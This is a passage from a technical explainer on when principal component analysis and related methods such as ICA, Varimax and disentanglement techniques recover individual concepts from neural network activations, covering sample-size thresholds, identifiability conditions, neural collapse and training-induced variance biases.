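The limit can be lower if something is known about the direction. Feldman and colleagues consider directions with only m nonzero coordinates. If m is small compared with √n, an algorithm can find those coordinates below the PCA threshold by setting small entries of the sample covariance to zero before computing the leading eigenvector. At d = 4,096 and n = 500, the concept would have to be confined to fewer than about 20 coordinates of the activation. The method doesn't help when the concept direction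 is spread over most coordinates.

Banks and Moore show that clusters can also be detectable well below PCA's threshold when there are many of them. With k equally common clusters whose means point in random directions, the between-class variance b spreads over k − 1 dimensions, so PCA needs b/(k − 1) > σ²√γ. With n = d and 100 clusters, PCA needs b > 99σ², but Banks and Moore's bound guarantees that detection is possible in principle from about 52σ². Unlike PCA, an exhaustive search over the ways to divide the examples can use the fact that each example belongs to exactly one cluster.

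Lesieur, De Bacco and colleagues (2016), in *Phase transitions and optimal algorithms in high-dimensional Gaussian mixture clustering*, calculate that this gap starts at 4 + 2√(n/d) clusters, or six when n = d. They use methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous. Both papers conjecture that no fast algorithm can exploit the gap, so its practical value is doubtful.

### Near-tied eigenvalues

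The spiked model treats the sampling error exactly but makes strong assumptions about Σ. The Davis–Kahan theorem assumes almost nothing and gives only an upper limit on the error. In the version by Yu, Wang and Samworth, the angle θ between the j-th eigenvector of Σ and the j-th eigenvector of Σ̂ satisfies

sin θ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / gap,

where ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference between the two matrices, and the gap is the distance from the j-th eigenvalue of Σ to its nearest neighbour. For a block of q consecutive components, the theorem compares the two q-dimensional subspaces. The square root of the sum of the squared sines of the angles between them is at most

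2 min(√q ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖, ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖_F) / gap,

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap now runs from the block to the nearest eigenvalue outside it, and distances between eigenvalues inside the block don't count.

Suppose two concepts at right angles give Σ eigenvalues of 5 and 4.9, all the other eigenvalues are 1, and ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ is 0.2. For PC1 alone, the gap is 0.1 and the bound is 4, which is useless because a sine never exceeds 1. For the plane of PC1 and PC2, the gap is 3.9 and the bound is 0.145, so the plane tilts by at most about 8°, but the theorem gives no useful limit on how far PC1 and PC2 can rotate within it.

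Those directions do move, because scores along the two true directions are uncorrelated in the population but not in a finite sample. In n normally distributed examples, their covariance is typically around √(5 × 4.9/n), which is 0.05 for n = 10,000. The two variances differ by only 0.1, so a covariance of this size rotates PC1 by about 22° towards the other concept. Keeping the typical rotation to 5° would take about 320,000 examples, and if the variances were exactly equal, no sample size would be enough. An analyst who recomputes the components on resampled data, as in a bootstrap, would see PC1 and PC2 turn within a nearly fixed plane.

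Davis–Kahan is useful for predicting which components will be unstable but not for estimating how many samples they need, because its bound is too pessimistic when d is comparable to n. *No Statistical-Computational Gap in Spiked Matrix Models with Generative Network Priors* calls error bounds of this general kind uninformative in that regime. With β = 4, σ = 1 and n = d = 4,096, as before, noise alone raises the largest background eigenvalue from 1 to about 4, so ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ is at least 3. The gap is 4, so the bound on sin θ is at least 1.5, even though the actual alignment is 0.75.

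### Where activations break the assumptions

The formulas assume equal background variance, well-behaved tails and independent examples. Activations are unlikely to satisfy any of these.

Unequal background variance is the best understood departure. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi replace √γ with a threshold that depends on the whole distribution of noise singular values, and they give corresponding limits for directions and scores. Their result requires the signal to be randomly oriented relative to the noise, which would not hold for a concept that lies mostly along high-variance directions. When n is much smaller than d, unequal variance probably makes separation harder. In the pairs argument, the noise in an inner product has variance tr(Σ_W²), which for a fixed total variance is smallest when all directions have equal variance.

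Whitening can equalise the background noise if a separate estimate of the noise covariance is available. Bandeira and colleagues describe a way to estimate the noise range from the data themselves. Their method shuffles each coordinate independently across the examples, which keeps its variance but breaks its correlation with other coordinates, and then repeats the PCA. Components whose variance exceeds the largest value from the shuffled data, after allowing for random fluctuation, count as structure. They can still reflect nuisances such as sentence length rather than concepts such as truth, because shuffling removes the correlations due to both.

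When activations have heavy tails, a few extreme ones can determine PC1. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (Feng, 2026) describes a remedy, spatial-sign PCA, which subtracts a robust centre from each activation, rescales the result to length 1, and then applies PCA. Lee's rescaling was similar but used distances from the origin. For elliptical distributions, which have the contours of a normal distribution but can have much heavier tails, spatial-sign rescaling leaves the population components and their order unchanged.

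Feng's finite-sample guarantee is weak in high dimensions. The rescaled data have a total variance of 1, so the eigenvalue gap in the example with β = 4 and d = 4,096 shrinks to about 0.001. The bound then becomes informative only above half a billion samples, though the method probably needs far fewer. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover a mixture of two separated classes, because such a mixture is not elliptical.

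Dependence between samples is the least understood factor, although it may matter most when a researcher uses every token of a text. Tokens from one text share a topic and a style, so 10,000 activations from 100 texts contain much less information than 10,000 activations from separate texts. A formula from survey statistics roughly estimates the loss. If each text contributes m tokens and the noise in any two of them has correlation ρ, the average over all n tokens is only as precise as an average over n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent tokens. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.3, the 10,000 activations give the same precision as about 330 independent ones. The formula applies to averages, and the effect on the PCA threshold could differ. The texts can also form clusters, and the variance between them can displace the concept from the leading components.

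Taking one activation per text avoids the problem if the texts are independent. Lee's 85 statements are not independent, because they were built from 17 seed cases. In the equal-variance model with d = 2,560, the threshold for β is 5.5 with 85 independent examples and 12.3 with 17. If the classes are balanced, PC1 would contain no information about coherence unless the class means were at least 4.7σ apart with 85 examples, or 7σ apart with 17.

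## When each component matches one concept

Most datasets vary in several concepts at once. PCA can find the subspace that contains all of them and still return components that each mix two or three. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, prove that each component matches a single concept if three conditions hold:

- The concepts are uncorrelated across the dataset.
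- Their variances are all different, and none is zero.
- Their directions are at right angles to each other.

### Why the three conditions are enough

Let z_j be the score of concept j in an example, such as how formal a text is, and let the unit vector h_j be the concept's direction. With K concepts, the centred activation is x = z₁h₁ + … + z_K h_K, or x = Hz, where the columns of H are the directions and z is the vector of scores.

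If the directions are at right angles, H is an orthogonal matrix. So is V, the matrix whose columns are the principal components. The scores on the components are y = Vᵀx = Qz, where Q = VᵀH is orthogonal too. Let S be the covariance matrix of the concept scores. It is diagonal, because the concepts are uncorrelated. PCA makes the component scores uncorrelated, so their covariance matrix

QSQᵀ = Λ

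is also diagonal. Multiplying both sides by Qᵀ on the left gives SQᵀ = QᵀΛ, which means that every row of Q is an eigenvector of S. A diagonal matrix with all-different entries has only the coordinate axes as eigenvectors. Each row of Q therefore contains a single 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere, so each component score equals one concept score, up to sign.

The theorem assumes as many concepts as dimensions and no noise. Adding equal background variance in every direction leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, so if there are K concepts and more than K dimensions, the first K components are the concept directions in order of variance. The proof uses only covariances, so the scores can have any distribution, including a normal one. It also assumes Σ is known exactly.

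### Ties

A concept that never varies leaves no trace in Σ. For example, a dataset written entirely in English has no component for language.

When two concepts have equal variance, PCA may return mixtures of them instead of the concepts themselves. Suppose two uncorrelated concepts lie along perpendicular directions, each with variance 1. The variance along a direction in their plane at angle θ from the first is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 for every θ, and the scores along any two perpendicular directions in the plane are uncorrelated. At 45°, each component is an even mixture of the two concepts, yet the components meet every requirement of PCA as well as the concept directions do.

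Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023), in *σ-PCA*, distinguish three cases. If all variances differ, PCA recovers every direction up to sign. If some are equal, it recovers the directions with distinct variances but only an arbitrary rotation of the rest. If all are equal, it recovers only the subspace. They add that software may return the same arbitrary rotation every time, since computed eigenvalues are rarely exactly equal. So getting the same components twice from one matrix is not evidence that they match concepts.

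A balanced dataset can create ties between concepts. Two binary concepts with |δ| = 4, each present in half of the examples, both have b = 4. If one is present in only 20% of the examples and the two remain uncorrelated, its b falls to 2.56, which breaks the tie.

### Correlated concepts

Now let the two unit-variance concepts have a correlation of 0.3. Their covariance matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.3 off it. The components are the sum and the difference of the concepts, each divided by √2, with eigenvalues 1.3 and 0.7. The size of the correlation affects only the eigenvalues. With a correlation of 0.01, the eigenvalues would be 1.01 and 0.99, but the components would be the same.

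Unequal variances limit the damage. For concepts at right angles with standard deviations s₁ > s₂ and correlation ρ, PC1 tilts away from the first concept by an angle θ with

tan 2θ = 2ρs₁s₂ / (s₁² − s₂²).

With variances 4 and 1 and a correlation of 0.3, tan 2θ is 1.2/3 = 0.4, so PC1 tilts by about 11° and its alignment with the first concept is 0.96. The tilt depends on the ratio of the two variances:

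| Ratio of variances | Tilt at ρ = 0.1 | Tilt at ρ = 0.3 | Tilt at ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 32° | 40° | 43° |
| 2 | 8° | 20° | 30° |
| 4 | 4° | 11° | 19° |
| 16 | 2° | 5° | 9° |

These correlations depend on the dataset as much as on the network. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, for example, truth and log-probability had a correlation of 0.85. Suppose a network had separate directions for truth and log-probability, at right angles and with variance 1 each. On this dataset, PC1 would point along the sum of the two directions, with variance 1.85, and PC2 along their difference, with variance 0.15. A researcher would probably label PC1 "truth" and ignore PC2.

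### Directions that are not at right angles

Principal components are always at right angles, so if two concept directions are 60° apart, no pair of components can match both. If two concepts are uncorrelated, have equal variance s, and have directions separated by an angle φ, PC1 lies halfway between the two directions, and the eigenvalues of PC1 and PC2 are s(1 + cos φ) and s(1 − cos φ).

PCA's output does not show when this happens. For example, two concepts with variance 2.5 each and directions 53° apart can produce the same covariance matrix, with eigenvalues 4 and 1, as two concepts at right angles with variances 4 and 1. If the scores are normally distributed, the activations have the same distribution in both cases, so no amount of data would show which is correct.

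Leemann and colleagues think networks are rather unlikely to encode concepts at right angles, even when the concepts are uncorrelated. A network with more concepts than dimensions couldn't encode them all at right angles to each other.

### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) requires the concept directions to be linearly independent, but they don't have to be at right angles. Its conditions on the scores are stricter. The scores must be statistically independent, which is stronger than being uncorrelated, and at most one of them may have a normal distribution. Under these conditions, any linear map that produces independent scores recovers the concepts up to order, sign and scale. This is the version of the theorem that Leemann and colleagues take from Pierre Comon's 1994 work.

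ICA starts by whitening the data, dividing each principal component score by its standard deviation. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that the map from standardised concept scores to whitened activations must be orthogonal, because it turns one identity covariance matrix into another. Whitening therefore makes the concept directions perpendicular, and ICA then only has to find a rotation.

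ICA determines this rotation from the shape of the distributions, since every direction now has the same variance. A sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to a normal distribution than the variables themselves, so ICA searches for the directions along which the scores are furthest from normal.

Kurtosis can distinguish two independent concepts, z₁ and z₂, from their mixtures when each concept takes the values 1 and −1 equally often. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable's deviation from its mean, divided by its squared variance, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. Each concept has a kurtosis of 1. The 45° mixture (z₁ + z₂)/√2 is zero half the time and ±√2 otherwise, which gives a kurtosis of 2. Of all the directions in the plane, the two concepts have the kurtosis furthest from 3. PCA cannot identify them because the variance is the same in every direction.

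Two independent normal variables with equal variance have a circular joint distribution, which looks the same after any rotation, so ICA cannot separate them. If only one concept is normally distributed, the others determine the rotation.

ICA doesn't require perpendicular directions, but it can't rank concepts by variance because whitening discards the variances. Researchers often reduce the data to the leading principal components before running ICA, so ICA can't recover a concept that PCA has discarded. Kanavati and colleagues propose a compromise for concepts at right angles. Their method keeps PCA's perpendicular directions and its order by variance, and uses independence only to choose among rotations of components with equal variance.

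Classical ICA assumes that there are exactly as many concepts as dimensions and that the concepts are independent. Barez and colleagues doubt both assumptions for neural networks, but ICA can still be useful when its assumptions are only roughly true. *ICA Lens* (2026) applied it to activations from three families of language models. ICA did consistently better than PCA on sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can predict a concept from only a few components. The patterns found by manually annotating the ICA components included spelling patterns, local syntax and phrase templates.

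### Varimax rotation

Varimax, which Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958, is an older way to choose a rotation after PCA. It takes the first k components, scales their scores to equal variance, and finds the rotation that maximises the sum of the fourth powers of the scores. This favours components on which most examples score near zero and a few score very high or low. The rotated components span the same subspace as the original k, so they approximate the data equally well.

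In *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, Rohe and Zeng (2020) prove that Varimax rotation recovers the individual factors if they are independent and have a kurtosis above 3. A factor that is zero in more than five-sixths of the examples always meets the kurtosis condition. Statisticians long objected to Varimax because every rotation fits equally well when the factors are normally distributed, but Rohe and Zeng answer that the objection applies only in that case.

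Rohe and Zeng demonstrated the method on 300,000 New York Times articles, recording which of 102,660 words each article contained. When plotted on the leading principal components, the articles formed streaks at an angle to the axes. Varimax rotation aligned the streaks with the axes, as we would expect if most articles each belonged to only a few topics.

The kurtosis condition matters for data that interpretability researchers often use. A binary concept present in a share π of the examples has a kurtosis of 1/(π(1 − π)) − 3, which exceeds 3 only when the rarer class makes up less than about 21% of the examples. For two independent, balanced concepts, Varimax returns their sum and difference instead of the concepts themselves, because the sum and difference each have a kurtosis of 2, while each concept has a kurtosis of 1. An ICA algorithm that looks for departures from normality in either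 direction avoids this problem.

Rarity lowers b, which makes it harder for PCA to find the subspace, but it also makes the concepts easier to tell apart once the subspace is known. Varimax is probably most useful with a large, varied collection of texts in which each concept appears occasionally.

*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) adapts the approach to CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in one space. It proves that the Varimax objective identifies the concepts, though not their order, under statistical assumptions that allow some concepts to be expressed more strongly than others.

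### Concepts that depend on each other

ICA and Varimax both require concepts to be independent, but many concepts occur together. Leemann and colleagues give the example of jack-o'-lanterns and dark backgrounds in photographs. For images, they propose two methods that make no assumption about how the scores are distributed. Both methods use gradients, which measure how much each coordinate of the activation changes when a pixel changes.

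Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) assumes that small changes in different concepts affect different pixels of an image, as with the colour of a bird's wing and the shape of its head. The network must represent the concepts linearly, and its activations must not respond to image changes that the concepts could not produce. Let J be the matrix of gradients for one image, with one row per activation coordinate and one column per pixel. DMA looks for a matrix M such that no two rows of MJ are non-zero at the same pixel. Each row of M then reads out one concept. To find M, the algorithm takes the absolute values of MJ, scales each row to length 1, and measures how much the rows overlap, averaged over many images.

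Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) allows concepts to affect the same pixels, as long as their effects are at right angles when written as vectors over all pixels. It also requires the strength of each concept's effect to change by a different ratio between two images. The proof uses the same argument about diagonal matrices as the PCA theorem, with these ratios in place of the variances. Equal ratios cause the same problem as equal variances. For example, if the left and right halves of a sky always affect the image equally, IMA can't distinguish them from the upper and lower halves.

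Leemann and colleagues first tested the methods on artificial images that met one set of conditions and violated the other. They scored the results from 0 to 1, with the highest scores when each discovered direction predicts exactly one true concept and each concept is predicted by one direction. In images with four separate bars, the concepts affected different pixels but the gradient magnitudes were all equal, and only DMA recovered the concepts perfectly. In images with a single bar that changed its colour, width and position, only IMA succeeded.

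The main experiment used Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered scenes with six known factors, such as the colour of the floor and the size of an object. Leemann and colleagues resampled the images so that two of the factors were correlated. They then trained four kinds of variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a few latent numbers and reconstructs the image from them. With three choices of correlated pair, this gave twelve combinations, each repeated with five random seeds. The average scores over the twelve were:

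| Directions | Average score |
|---|---|
| PCA | 0.34 |
| ICA | 0.51 |
| The VAE's own latent axes | 0.58 |
| IMA | 0.60 |
| DMA | 0.63 |

DMA scored highest in eleven of the twelve combinations. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 29%" is relative to the VAE's own axes. PCA scored between 5% and 75% lower than those axes in every combination.

PCA probably did poorly more because the variances were nearly equal than because of the correlation. VAE training pushes the latent numbers towards a standard normal distribution, in which every direction has variance 1, and PCA can't reliably separate directions with nearly equal variances. Its lowest scores, 0.16 to 0.17, came from DipVAE, a variant that penalises correlations between the latent numbers and deviations of their variances from 1. The experiment is therefore a hard test of PCA, and other networks may have more unequal variances.

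A second experiment used a network with a six-dimensional activation, trained to classify the same scenes. Without added correlation, ICA scored 0.65, DMA 0.37 and PCA 0.34. ICA had an advantage because the classes formed separate clusters, which are far from a normal distribution. With a moderate correlation between two factors, ICA fell to 0.31, while DMA scored 0.39 and PCA 0.37, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. At the strongest correlation, DMA scored 0.44, ICA 0.41 and PCA 0.24.

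Leemann and colleagues also applied DMA to ResNet50, an image classifier, using photographs of birds. One direction ran from black birds to white ones, but the dataset has no complete list of true concepts to score the directions against. Applying the methods to language models remains speculative, because text has no pixels and it is unclear what it would mean for tone and topic to affect separate parts of a sentence.

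### Why VAE axes resemble principal components

The ideal VAE objective doesn't by itself explain why the VAEs' own axes score well, because it doesn't favor any axes. It compares the latent numbers with a standard normal distribution, which is the same after any rotation. Rotating the latent space and undoing the rotation in the decoder, which reconstructs the image, therefore leaves the objective unchanged.

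*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) traces the preference to a computational shortcut. During training, a VAE adds random noise to the latent numbers before it reconstructs the image. Most implementations simplify the computation by giving each latent number its own amount of noise, uncorrelated with the noise in the others. The training objective also penalizes precision, so the network has to allocate a limited amount of precision to the places where it matters most.

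Their example has two latent numbers x and y and a decoder that outputs (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y). If the noise variances are σ_x² and σ_y², the expected squared error is

50σ_x² + 3σ_y²,

where 50 and 3 are the squared lengths of the decoder's two columns. Fix the precision budget so that σ_xσ_y = 1. The lowest possible error is then 2√(50 × 3) = 24.5, with much less noise on x than on y. After a 45° rotation of the latent space, the squared lengths become 30.5 and 22.5, and the lowest error rises to 52.4. Both latent numbers now matter about equally, so the network can't save precision on either.

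In general, the error depends on the product of the column lengths, which is smallest when the columns are at right angles. In the example, a rotation of about 5° puts them at right angles and lowers the error to 23.2. The result is PCA if the decoder is linear, and a version of PCA around each data point if it is nonlinear. As with PCA, the axes are unique only if the decoder stretches each by a different amount.

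To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues trained VAEs whose noise could be correlated, which restores the symmetry. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, the disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder without noise. The angles between the decoder's columns also moved away from right angles, almost as far as those in a random decoder. This is good evidence that the shortcut aligns the axes, though 0.33 is still low on a scale from 0 to 1.

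### What the impossibility result rules out

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that disentanglement without labels is impossible in general. If two or more concepts are independent and have a continuous joint distribution, infinitely many invertible functions turn them into new variables with the same joint distribution, even though each new variable depends on every concept.

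One such map converts each concept to a normal variable with variance 1, rotates the normal variables, and converts each back to its original distribution. The new variables are independent because rotation keeps independent normal variables of equal variance independent.

Any process that generates activations from the original concepts can then be rewritten to generate the same activations, with the same probabilities, from the mixed variables. A method that uses only activations must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

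The theorem rules out any method guaranteed to recover the concepts for every generating process, but it does not apply once the process is restricted. It does not cover ICA, which assumes a linear process and non-normal concepts, because the map above is nonlinear unless the concepts are normal. It does not cover PCA either, because PCA assumes right angles and unequal variances. In the example with eigenvalues 4 and 1, only these assumptions favour the perpendicular pair over the pair 53° apart.

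Other restrictions also make recovery possible. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs for nonlinear processes in which the concepts have suitable patterns over time. *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each measured quantity depends on only one hidden variable. This is plausible for climate data, where a hidden variable can describe a whole region, but for activations it would require every coordinate to respond to only one concept. The proof in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) assumes independent concepts whose local effects are at right angles. The paper claims to challenge the impossibility result directly, but it is better read as adding another restriction under which recovery is possible.

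In practice, such assumptions are hard to check without labels. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE-based methods and seven image datasets. The random seed and training settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify those models without knowing the true factors.

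## How training changes the variance of task-relevant features

Training shapes the variances of a network's features. In one well-studied case, it produces nearly ideal conditions for separating classes. Late in the training of an image classifier, images of the same class end up with almost the same activation in the last layer.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained image classifiers long after they had fitted their training data. They used three network architectures and seven datasets, each with equally many images per class. In these networks, a linear classifier turns the last-layer activation into one score for each of C classes. Once nearly every training image was classified correctly, further training had four effects, which Papyan and colleagues call neural collapse:

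- The within-class covariance Σ_W shrinks towards zero.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible.
- The classifier's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
- The network's decision comes to match the nearest class mean.

When Σ_W vanishes, Σ = Σ_W + S_B reduces to S_B, which has C − 1 non-zero eigenvalues. The first C − 1 components then span the class means and hold nearly all the variance. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023) measured the decline in within-class variance using a ratio of within-class to between-class variance. After 1,000 passes through the data, the logarithm of the ratio was near −10 for every combination of network and dataset except one, where it was about −6. If the logarithm is natural, −10 corresponds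 to a ratio of about 0.00005.

These figures describe the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, did not collapse in the same way on test images. In several settings, models that collapsed more on the training data performed worse on the test data. A researcher who runs PCA on new inputs should therefore expect more within-class variance than in the training images.

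Collapse also helps PCA only with the concepts labelled in training. In a network trained to tell cats from dogs, full collapse would remove fur colour from the last layer, because colour varies mostly within each class. PCA on that layer could then find the species but not the colour.

### Why the components tie

Neural collapse separates the classes completely, but with more than two classes it leaves the individual principal components arbitrary. Because the classes are balanced and their means are equally far apart, all C − 1 between-class eigenvalues are equal, as with the three classes at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Every direction in the span of the centred class means, including the means themselves, is therefore an eigenvector, and PCA may return any C − 1 perpendicular directions in that span.

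With ten classes, a randomly chosen direction in the nine-dimensional span has an average alignment of 1/9 with a given class mean. No rotation of the components could match all the classes, because there are ten class means, about 96° apart, and only nine components, at right angles to each other. In a real network the variances are only approximately equal, and small differences between the class means determine the components. Clustering would find the classes easily, since each is a tight group of points.

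The exception is the two-class case, where there is only one between-class direction, so PC1 is the direction of δ and the network meets both senses of disentangling.

### Unequal class sizes

Unequal class sizes can break the ties. Most theory on this question uses the unconstrained features model, which lets training set the last-layer activations to any value. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023) solved this model for squared-error loss without a bias term in *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*. In their solution, the examples of each class still collapse to a single point. The class means, before centring, are at right angles to each other, and their lengths depend on the class sizes.

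Without centring, PCA would then recover the classes one by one. Each class mean μ_c is an eigenvector of the uncentred matrix, with eigenvalue π_c|μ_c|². In Dang and colleagues' solution, this eigenvalue grows roughly as the square root of the class size when regularisation (the penalty on large weights and activations) is weak. If three classes have sizes in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1, their eigenvalues are in the ratio of about 4 : 2 : 1, and each component matches one class.

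Centring breaks this correspondence. In the same example, it leaves two components, and PC1 contrasts the two larger classes. PC1's alignment is 0.63 with the mean of the middle-sized class and 0.36 with the mean of the largest.

Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, studied cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, in the limit of vanishing regularisation. They show that the singular value decomposition of a simple label matrix determines the best arrangement of the activations. The matrix has one column per example, with 1 − 1/C in the row of the correct class and −1/C elsewhere. One of their examples has two classes of 50 examples and two of 5. Working out the centred components for this case gives:

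| Component | What it separates | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | The two large classes from each other | 64% |
| PC2 | The two small classes from each other | 20% |
| PC3 | Large classes from small ones | 16% |

No two components have equal variance any longer, but each is a contrast between classes, so an analyst looking for one component per class would not find it. If three classes had the same size, two of the components would again have equal variance.

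These solutions describe where training should end up, but real networks may not get there. In Thrampoulidis and colleagues' experiments, convergence worsened as the imbalance grew. Severe imbalance can also merge rare classes. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) derives the threshold beyond which the classifier's weight vectors for the rare classes coincide. This threshold depends on the class sizes and the strength of regularisation, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that weak regularisation avoids the problem. In Dang and colleagues' model, the mean of a class with too few examples shrinks to zero, so neither PCA nor any other method could distinguish two such classes.

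### Earlier layers of an image classifier

Neural collapse describes the last layer, but interpretability researchers often study earlier ones. In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harlev, Stinis and colleagues (2023) examined a pretrained ResNet-18 that correctly classified 92.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They recorded activations after the first pooling layer and after each of the network's eight blocks, rescaled every coordinate to variance 1, and computed the principal components from the training images.

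They then kept the first k components, for many values of k, trained three classifiers on the component scores, and evaluated them on the test images. The first classifier takes a vote among the 10 nearest training examples, the second picks the class with the nearest mean, and the third is a support vector machine, which separates classes with flat boundaries.

Up to block 4, the nearest-neighbour classifier peaked at about 100 components and then became considerably worse, the nearest-mean classifier levelled off at about the same point, and the support vector machine kept improving with more components. The low-variance components therefore contained information about the classes that the first 100 lacked.

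From block 5 onwards, all three classifiers reached the network's own accuracy within the first ten components, and adding more did not improve it. In blocks 6 to 8, two or three components were enough for 90% of the best accuracy. In this later half of the network, the components needed for that accuracy accounted for only 20% to 40% of the variance.

The other 60% to 80% of the variance may also reflect differences between classes rather than noise. Under neural collapse with ten balanced classes, nine tied components hold 11% of the variance each, so two or three of them hold 22% to 33%, and most of the rest also lies between classes. Classification can do without that remaining variance only because ten tight clusters usually remain distinct when projected onto a plane. Components can therefore separate classes well while capturing less than a third of the between-class variance, provided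 that the within-class variance is small enough.

Harlev and colleagues suggest that the network is fully collapsed from block 5 onward. They inferred this indirectly from the agreement between classifiers and did not report the within-class variance. Their evidence also comes from one network and one dataset, and rescaling the coordinates changes the geometry somewhat. However, they cite earlier work by Rangamani and colleagues that supports the general trend, finding that within-class variance falls relative to between-class variance with depth.

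### Easy and hard features

A classifier with ten mutually exclusive classes performs only one task. When a network instead computes several independent features, their variances can differ greatly, even if it computes all of them perfectly.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small four-layer networks on lists of 32 binary inputs. Each network had two outputs, one for an easy feature and one for a hard feature. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining 27 inputs were noise. The two features were independent, and each was present in half the examples. The networks reached perfect test accuracy on both features.

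Lampinen and colleagues then used linear regression to measure the share of variance in the second-to-last layer that each feature explained. For a binary feature, this share is essentially b divided by the total variance. Across ten training runs, the easy feature explained far more variance than the hard one. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest.

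On a plot of PC1 and PC2, the activations formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. The network identified the easy feature perfectly with only two components kept, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until at least four were kept. In a related analysis, Lampinen and colleagues report that the hard feature appears in PC3, and that training on additional easy features moved it to later components. An analyst who saw only the first two components would conclude that the network computes one simple feature.

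The hard feature's direction still affects the output. Lampinen and colleagues added multiples of each feature's difference of means to the activations. This flipped the network's answer for that feature on every example. The answer for the other feature changed only at very large multiples of the hard direction. Flipping the hard feature's answer also took a smaller change to the activations than flipping the other feature's answer.

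They tested two explanations for the gap:

- **Learning order.** The network learns the easy feature first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated.
- **Several ways to compute the hard feature.** A network can build a complicated feature from different intermediate steps, and these steps take up variance too. Lampinen and colleagues counted the variance explained by every combination of the relevant inputs, which covers any such step. This alone didn't close the gap either.

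Training on the hard feature first and also counting all the input combinations eliminated the gap, and in some cases slightly reversed it. The two causes together therefore seem to explain most of the effect in these networks.

Lampinen and colleagues also found that features present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than features present in 50%. They suggest that the network learns common features earlier because they receive more updates. But part of the difference follows from the frequencies alone, since b would be 64% lower for the rare features even if the class means were equally far apart.

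The preference for easy features is common but not universal. In transformers that produced a sequence of answers, features had more variance near the output if they were reported earlier or had more possible values. For example, which noun was the subject had more variance than whether that noun was plural. In image networks without residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it), colour, the easiest feature, had the most variance. ResNets, which have these connections, favoured shape, although they also learned colour first. With the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the small networks ended up slightly favouring the hard feature.

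The bias can help PCA recover concepts by making the variances of features unequal, which is one of the conditions for matching components to concepts. But it also makes a component's rank a poor guide to whether the network computes the corresponding feature.

### Does more variance mean more effect on the loss?

There is a theoretical argument that rank does reflect importance. Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, compare an activation h with g, the negative gradient of the loss with respect to h. For a unit vector v, the square of gᵀv measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change in h along v. They propose that training tends to produce

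E[hhᵀ] ∝ E[ggᵀ],

where E is the average over the training data. If this holds, the directions with the largest activations are also those to which the loss is most sensitive. Ziyin and colleagues point out that studying the largest principal components of a hidden layer would be hard to justify without some link of this kind.

The argument depends on two effects balancing. Each training step changes the weights that produce h, which moves h along g. Because each step uses only a few examples, these movements are partly random and spread the activations out most where the gradients are large. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, shrinks the activations in proportion to their size. If training has settled at a local minimum and the lengths of h and g are nearly constant, the two matrices become proportional.

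This proportionality is part of a broader hypothesis that activations, gradients and weights all align with each other. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, for a classifier that fits its data perfectly and meets a condition on its gradients, the full hypothesis is equivalent to neural collapse. Full alignment also makes all the non-zero eigenvalues of E[hhᵀ] equal, so in this ideal case the eigenvalues distinguish relevant directions from irrelevant ones but don't rank the relevant ones.

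In experiments, the alignment was strong in the last layers of a ResNet-18 and weaker in earlier layers. Ziyin and colleagues also trained a six-layer transformer with 100 million parameters on web text. Its activation and gradient covariances were more similar to each other than several baseline pairs were, such as the covariances of different attention heads. In the first layer, the activation eigenvalues grew as the cube of the gradient eigenvalues, so doubling the gradient variance would correspond to eight times the activation variance. They grew as the square in the second layer and in direct proportion in later layers.

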